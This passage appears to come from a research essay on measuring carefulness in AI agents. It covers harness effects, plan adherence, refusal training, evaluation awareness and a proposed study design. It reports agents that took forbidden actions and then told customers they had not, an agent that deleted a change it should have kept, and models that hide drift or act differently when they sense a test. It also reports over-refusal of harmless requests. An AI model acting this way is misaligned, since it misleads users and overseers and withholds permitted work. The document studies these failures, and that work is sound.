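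Raising a model's effort setting doesn't make every kind of behavior more careful. In one coding benchmark, where the project's history contained the correct fix, GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at its second-highest setting. In another case, GLM-5.2 did more checking at maximum effort but also rewrote a project's history and removed a change it should have kept. More effort also made little difference to restraint when *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs that didn't exist. The model correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of runs at low effort and 65.8% at the highest setting, a difference within the margin of error.

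A carefulness score that rises with effort probably measures the amount of work more than the quality of judgment. Effort settings with the same name differ between models, so it is better to match models on the number of tokens they use.

Reasoning can also hide a change in a model's tendencies. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning off, its behavior shifted steadily as the share of harmful examples grew, but with reasoning on, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice until that share reached 90%. Researchers should therefore test carefulness with reasoning on and off, particularly if users can turn it off.

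### Harness

Huyut ran each of the four models in five harnesses. Adding the reviewer to an otherwise identical harness cut the share of runs with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4%. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next handled 93.6% of cases correctly with the reviewer, the best result of the four models. When it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its prompt, it handled 82.1% correctly, the worst result.

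*MedicalHarness* (2026) describes how to divide the variation in such scores among the model, the harness, their interaction (some harnesses suit some models better) and repeated runs. This method attributes about 25% of the variation in Huyut's 20 published averages to the model and 33% to the harness. The other 42% is a mixture of interaction and chance, which can't be separated because each model ran each case only once per harness. The four models were also similar in ability, which makes the harness look more important.

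The model can matter more than the harness when a wider range of models is compared. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which scores differed by 4.9 points across five harnesses and by 16.8 points across twelve models. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites another on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of software tasks in one harness and 34% in another. These figures measure task success, and carefulness may depend on the harness to a different degree.

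### Stated plans and completed plans

An agent that writes "I'll read the code, fix the bug, then run the tests" scores higher on the planful factor even if it never runs the tests.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often agents follow their own plans. Three models wrote plans and then worked in an ordinary harness that didn't enforce them. A program checked whether the agent completed the steps in the stated order, allowing for extra actions in between. Depending on the model, agents kept to their plans in 12–45% of runs on three benchmarks covering household, web and software tasks, and in 42–68% of runs on a fourth, also of web tasks.

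Agents kept to longer plans less often. On one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of plans with more than ten steps. On all four benchmarks, the model that wrote the longest plans on average also kept to them least often. This is partly because a long plan gives an agent more chances to miss a step. Even so, ranking models by how much planning they write could put the model that keeps to its plans least often at the top.

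An agent may have a good reason to depart from its plan, such as learning something that makes the plan obsolete. Following a bad plan can also do harm. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analyzed 21,120 runs of programming agents and found that a poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan. A fair score would compare the agent's actions with its latest stated plan, and count a change as a failure only if the agent never announced it.

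An agent's statements to the user can be equally misleading. In 26% of the violations that Huyut found, the agent took a forbidden action and then told the customer it had not. A reviewer who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. Using a language model as the reviewer could add a bias toward long answers. In Contreras's study, language models' ratings of verbosity correlated .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings.

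### Refusal training

Training models to refuse harmful requests can make them hold back more generally. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models and found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Such models would score as careful on a test made up only of risky tasks.

Paired tasks like those in *AgentAbstain* show when a model refuses too readily, because it also refuses the task it should carry out. Huyut likewise counted unnecessary refusals separately from violations. These refusals stayed at about 1.5% when the reviewer was added, so the reviewer didn't reduce violations just by blocking more actions.

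### Recognizing a test

A model that recognizes a test might work more carefully because tests usually reward care, or it might take more risks because nothing real is at stake. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes both possibilities. The researchers used activation steering to raise or lower models' awareness of being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this changed safety-related behavior, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

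Evaluation awareness rarely shows in a model's replies. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six open models. The classifier distinguished test questions from real users' messages better than chance in every model, yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test questions showed no sign of awareness. Searching the trajectory for phrases like "this looks like a test" would therefore miss most cases.

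The classifier may simply have detected the format of the questions. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such classifiers respond mainly to the structured format of benchmark questions and work poorly on free-form ones. Recognizing a test doesn't always change behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) treats recognizing a test and acting on that recognition as separate, and cites research in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%.

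Researchers can make a test less obvious by giving the agent a request that a real user might make. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. With an open model, researchers can also change its internal activations directly, which is called steering. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua (2026) trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often during tests. Steering then made it write code during a test as it would for a real user. If similar steering made an agent check its work less, its carefulness score would partly reflect its recognition that it was being tested. These studies did not measure ordinary careful acts, such as opening every file or admitting a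 failed upload, so they don't show how much test recognition affects carefulness scores.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to test whether a trait is distinct from other traits and from the method used to measure it. A researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and puts the correlations among all the measurements in one table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

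Suppose a researcher measures carefulness and capability in many models. For each trait, the model answers a questionnaire, a person rates its trajectories, and a program scores its behavior. The program measures carefulness by counting completed checks and capability by counting solved problems.

In this invented example, each score depends on the trait with a weight of .7 and on the method with a weight of .4. The two traits correlate at .3 because skilled models are somewhat more careful. The diagonal gives each measure's reliability.

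| | Care: questionnaire | Care: observer | Care: behavior | Capability: questionnaire | Capability: observer | Capability: behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care: questionnaire | .80 | | | | | |
| Care: observer | .49 | .80 | | | | |
| Care: behavior | .49 | .49 | .80 | | | |
| Capability: questionnaire | .31 | .15 | .15 | .80 | | |
| Capability: observer | .15 | .31 | .15 | .49 | .80 | |
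| Capability: behavior | .15 | .15 | .31 | .49 | .49 | .80 |

If each measure loads .7 on its trait and .4 on its method, two measures of the same trait that use different methods should correlate .49 (.7 × .7). If carefulness and capability themselves correlate .3, a measure of one should correlate .15 (.7 × .7 × .3) with a measure of the other when the methods differ. Using the same method for both adds .16 (.4 × .4), which raises the correlation to .31.

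*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics paper, restates Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading the matrix. Reliabilities should be the highest values. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well, and more strongly than measures of different traits, even when the measures of different traits share a method. The example passes because .49 is higher than both .31 and .15.

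Two other patterns would count against a distinct trait:

| Correlation between | Distinct trait | Carefulness is mostly capability | Scores mostly reflect the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefulness measured in two ways | .49 | .49 | .04 |
| Carefulness and capability, same method | .31 | .63 | .65 |
| Carefulness and capability, different methods | .15 | .47 | .01 |

In the middle column, the traits correlate .95, so we could predict a model's carefulness almost perfectly from its capability. The measures of carefulness still agree with each other, so their agreement alone doesn't show that carefulness is distinct from capability. In the last column, the weights are .2 for the trait and .8 for the method. This could happen if models described themselves flatteringly on both questionnaires and observers gave high ratings to any well-written trajectory.

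The matrix can also reveal a real trait that questionnaires fail to measure. Observers' ratings and behavior would then agree on which models are careful, while self-ratings would agree with neither. Contreras's results for caution look somewhat like this, but the people and language models in that study rated the same replies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between an observer and a separate record of actions.

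Existing AI benchmarks often fail this kind of test. Desai and colleagues applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to 56 benchmarks. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format was about twice as strong a predictor of similar model rankings as a shared concept was (coefficients of .275 and .138). One popular social bias test produced model rankings closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. Similarly, if the same language model scored both carefulness and capability, the correlation between the two scores might come largely from the shared judge.

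Careful habits may also correlate across models only because each varies with model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the main factor behind a set of benchmark scores can be little more than a proxy for size. Researchers should therefore check whether careful habits still correlate among models of similar size and capability. If the same training improves both capability and carefulness, adjusting for capability could remove some real carefulness too, so researchers should report results with and without the adjustment.

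### A feasible study

A good task for measuring carefulness is easy to do and easy to skip. Here are four examples, one for each facet:

| Facet | Task | Careful act | What a program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | Add ten letters to an archive with an obvious naming scheme | Follows the scheme without being told | The new file names |
| Productiveness | Find which of 25 short invoices lack a date | Reads all 25 | The files opened and the lines read |
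| Responsibility | Upload three files, one of which fails | Reports the failure | The status entered for each file |
| Deliberation | Delete a named report, when either one or two files fit the name | Asks only when two files fit | Whether a question comes before the deletion |

Before the main study, the researchers would tell every model to perform each careful act. They would drop any task on which a model failed more than, say, 5% of the time, because those failures could reflect a lack of skill. They would also drop tasks on which every model was careful without being told. Huyut had this problem in a pilot, where every harness got at least 97% of cases right, and made the cases more realistic before the main study.

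With 40 models, 16 tasks (four per facet), three harnesses and ten repetitions, the study would need 19,200 runs, slightly fewer than *AM-Bench* used. A smaller set of models would repeat the tasks at different effort settings and with obvious signs that they were being tested. The researchers would also record success on harder tasks and at least one unrelated habit, such as how often a model searches the web. A questionnaire and human ratings of a sample of trajectories would complete the matrix.

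Two checks from Kaplan would show whether the score works. In a null test, researchers compare two sets of runs from the same model, whose scores should differ only by chance. In a known-dose test, they change a model by a known amount. Here, they could fine-tune four copies of one model on examples in which the agent skips its checks 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. A useful score would fall steadily as that percentage rises.

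*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends deciding in advance what counts as one independent observation. In comparisons between models, each model counts as one observation, even though it has 480 runs. To account for similarities within model families, the researchers should resample whole families when they calculate confidence intervals, as Desai and colleagues do.

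They should publish their predictions before the main runs. Huyut did so, and some of the predictions turned out to be wrong, including that the reviewer would increase unnecessary refusals. For carefulness, reasonable predictions would be:

- Models keep roughly the same rank on each careful act when the harness changes.
- Acts from different facets correlate about .50 across models, and more strongly with each other than with capability or web searching.
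- The same pattern appears within and between developers.
- A model's carefulness score predicts its behavior on unseen tasks better than its capability score does.

If the first prediction alone held, agents would have stable habits but no common trait. Forty independent models would be enough to distinguish a correlation of .50 from zero (95% interval .22 to .70), but not a correlation of .30 (−.01 to .56). Both intervals would be wider if the models were related.

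The unseen tasks should come from a different kind of work. If the original tasks involved office files and code, the new ones might involve a clinic's appointment system, with different tools and a different harness. The researchers would publish their expected ranking of the models before running them on the new tasks. A score that predicted which agents double-checked a patient's appointment would be useful to the clinic even if nobody knew what caused the difference.
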